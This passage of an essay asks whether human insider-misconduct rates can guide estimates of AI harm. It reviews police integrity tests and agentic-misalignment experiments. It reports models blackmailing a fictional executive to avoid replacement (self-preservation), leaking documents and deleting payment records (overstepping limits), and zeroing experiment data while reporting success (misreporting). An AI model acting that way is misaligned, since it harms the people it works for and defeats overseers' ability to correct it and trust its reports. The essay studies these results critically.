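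These rates are hundreds of thousands of times higher than 5 in 10 million, but they don't apply to police officers in general. Many tests target officers already under suspicion, and DCAF doesn't separate minor failures from serious ones. Passing, however, doesn't always indicate honesty. In 15 of 40 random tests that reviewers examined in New York in 1996, the officers didn't appear to notice the bait. If officers can fail only when they notice it, the failure rate among those who noticed it was 1.6 times the rate for all 40. Only 18 per cent of New York's random tests in early 1996 involved a lone officer, and some officers in the other tests probably passed because a colleague might have reported a theft.

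There are also good arguments that ordinary figures are high enough, or even too high. Most misuse is petty, even among police officers with access to millions of records, so it may be wrong to assume that someone with a thousand times the reach would do a thousand times the damage. The highest estimates in the insider range also include minor incidents.

Many of an AI system's tasks are short, whereas fraud often takes months and sabotage usually follows a grievance that has built up over time. A system that copies someone summarising a document for ten minutes and then starts afresh would have little opportunity for either. It could copy the person's first hour in the job every time, so any gradual corruption from holding power would never begin.

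Designers can also be more selective than employers. They can test candidates with staged temptations, inspect every recorded action before training, and discard the bad ones, whereas an employer can't undo what an employee has already done. But this screening works only for harm that the designers can recognise, and the first act in a long fraud may look like ordinary bookkeeping.

A system that imitates people well would also learn that they behave differently when nobody is looking, and it might copy the difference. Copying people who are being watched might still be enough if the system learned only what they do. A clerk, for example, may act honestly from fear of an audit, but a system that learned only the clerk's actions might remain honest without the fear. Ordinary baselines would then be a fair guide to its harm rate.

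Ordinary baselines probably understate the harm rate for someone with broad access and no checks. Short tasks, careful screening and deleted recordings are ways to avoid imitating that person, but they don't show that the person would be safe. The low case may be about right for a screened demonstrator doing brief tasks with narrow tools. The middle case is a better starting point for a demonstrator with lasting control of an organisation's systems, though the high case is hard to rule out.

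### Language models in an insider's seat

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might serve as substitutes for the imagined demonstrator. Researchers have run simulations that give models a trusted insider's access, but mainly to test the models themselves.

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put 16 models from several companies in the role of Alex, an email agent at a fictional firm. Alex learned from the emails that an executive, Kyle, was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. In the main version, Alex also had instructions to serve American interests, while the firm was moving away from that goal. Alex could send emails without anyone's approval.

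Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and GPT-4o in 15 per cent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed him. In a separate test with a goal conflict but no threat, every model leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival firm, at rates from 4 to 100 per cent. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

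Whether the model believed the situation was real also seemed to matter. In another version of the experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was a test. This resembles the gap between how people behave in private and when others are watching. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its choice, and the researchers didn't assign the belief at random.

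These percentages are not base rates. The researchers rewrote the scenario repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and they deliberately closed off honest ways out. The emails also put the affair right next to the threat, which could have prompted the models to connect them, as a reader of fiction would. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that contrived stories show that models can behave unethically but reveal little about how often they would do so in ordinary use. It compares such research to early attempts to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers collected impressive anecdotes without measuring what chance or their own cues would produce. Anthropic also tested a version with no threat and no conflict, which answers part of this criticism but doesn't show how often real work would involve such a threat.

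### Why the rate fell to nearly zero

In a 2026 retest of 22 models, the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models covered (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7) blackmailed the executive in 0 or 1 per cent of runs. Their rates stayed that low even when they were told that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 still blackmailed the executive in 94 per cent of runs. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's own evaluation.

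Human nature didn't change in that year, so neither the 96 per cent nor the zero can measure what people would do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the earlier model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. Its safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, with almost no examples of acting through tools, so it fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on. The misbehaviour was also more common when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

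Jermyn had warned in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that designers who sample a language model often enough to find a brilliant human biologist may instead get a deceptive AI pretending to be one. A base distribution learned from text therefore includes people's ideas about machines as well as people's behaviour. Its harm rate could be much higher than the harm rate of the humans who wrote the text.

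Kutasov and colleagues also found that a low score can be misleading. When they trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations like those in three tests, its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its values brought the rate down to about 3 per cent. But training on examples so close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A small set of conversations in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the examples with explanations on the tests, and better in the audits.

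New scenarios still produce unauthorised behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) put 12 models in charge of a fictional AI experiment that raised a concern about the welfare of the AI being trained. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11, for instance by replacing the experiment's data with zeros and then reporting success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which almost never chose blackmail in the retest, interfered in 11 and 7 of 20 runs, though they told the team. These aren't base rates either, because the researchers had searched for scenarios that would cause trouble. But the interference resembles the danger Creighton saw in people who do wrong for a cause.

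In another scenario, Lynch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 help a company founder with the paperwork to close a business. It sent investors a notice with a figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, then removed the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite old board minutes. In other runs, the model refused to send the notice or warned the investors. A single average would hide the difference between helping a fraud and exposing it without permission.

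Small changes to the instructions can also change the rate greatly. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* reports that three lines of permissive text raised one small model's blackmail rate from 18 to 68 per cent. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, tested seven models using ideas from criminology about why people commit fraud. An instruction that implied a different way of reporting the facts raised the average rate of false records from 1.2 to 24.8 per cent. Models also used a forbidden tool more often when the permitted one had failed permanently than when it would soon work again. Changes that only raised the stakes had mixed effects.

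Qi and colleagues conclude that a model's rate of misconduct is specific to the condition in which it is measured. The difference between one diplomat's parking before and after enforcement suggests that the same is true of people. A harm rate measured in one setting, with one set of instructions, may therefore be useless for a quantilizer in another.

### The missing human control group

No published version of the blackmail test appears to have a human control group. Anthropic ran it only on models, and the 2026 retest also used only models, so nobody knows whether 96 per cent is higher or lower than the rate for people in Alex's position. Some critics argued online that many sane people would blackmail Kyle too, but without an experiment this is a guess. Anthropic notes that insider threats from humans are rare, which is true of ordinary workplaces but doesn't show what people would do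 in a scenario designed to leave them no honest way out.

Other tests do include people, but they measure different things. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), five people played a crime simulation and solved 19 of its 40 tasks. Their job was to succeed, so the result measures ability rather than willingness to commit a crime. *M3-BENCH* (2026) planned a comparison group of 50 people for games in which players' interests partly conflict. These games are closer to the payment games than to an insider's job.

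The nearest useful comparison comes from Köbis and colleagues, who recruited 975 people to carry out other participants' written instructions in the die-roll task. When told to cheat fully, about half of these people refused, although they would have earned more by complying. The language models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly always complied. Both people and models usually followed instructions to be honest. At least for these older models, a model's behaviour would therefore have overstated how readily people cheat on request. The comparison is limited because the experiment involved a few cents and explicit instructions, whereas nobody told Alex to blackmail anyone.

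More generally, language models are not yet reliable substitutes for human participants. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) repeats published human experiments with AI agents as the participants, and finds that current agents fall short of behaving like humans.

A proper control experiment would be hard to design. Researchers could pay people to work through the same emails under the same time pressure, but they would have to decide what threat corresponds to replacing an AI. Losing a temporary job is too mild if the model treats replacement as death, and no ethics board would let researchers threaten to kill participants. Researchers would also have to deceive participants into believing that Kyle was real. Police integrity tests convince officers that a staged situation is real, but they usually tempt them with money or goods rather than a chance to save themselves.
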